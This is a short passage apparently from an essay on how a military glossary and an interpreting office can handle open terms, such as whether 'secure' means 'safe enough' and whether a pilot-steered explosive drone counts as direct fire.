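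With such an office, a glossary can safely leave some wording open. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* notes that legislators sometimes choose broad language so that a law can adapt to changing circumstances, but that its value depends on institutions that guard against misinterpretation. The Army could keep "safe enough" in its definition of "secure", for example, and let commanders rule separately on what a convoy and a helicopter squadron need. It could also rule that an explosive drone counts as direct fire when a pilot steers it by camera. That ruling would settle the case of the pilot behind the hill for later orders but leave open the case of a drone that finds the bridge without a pilot.
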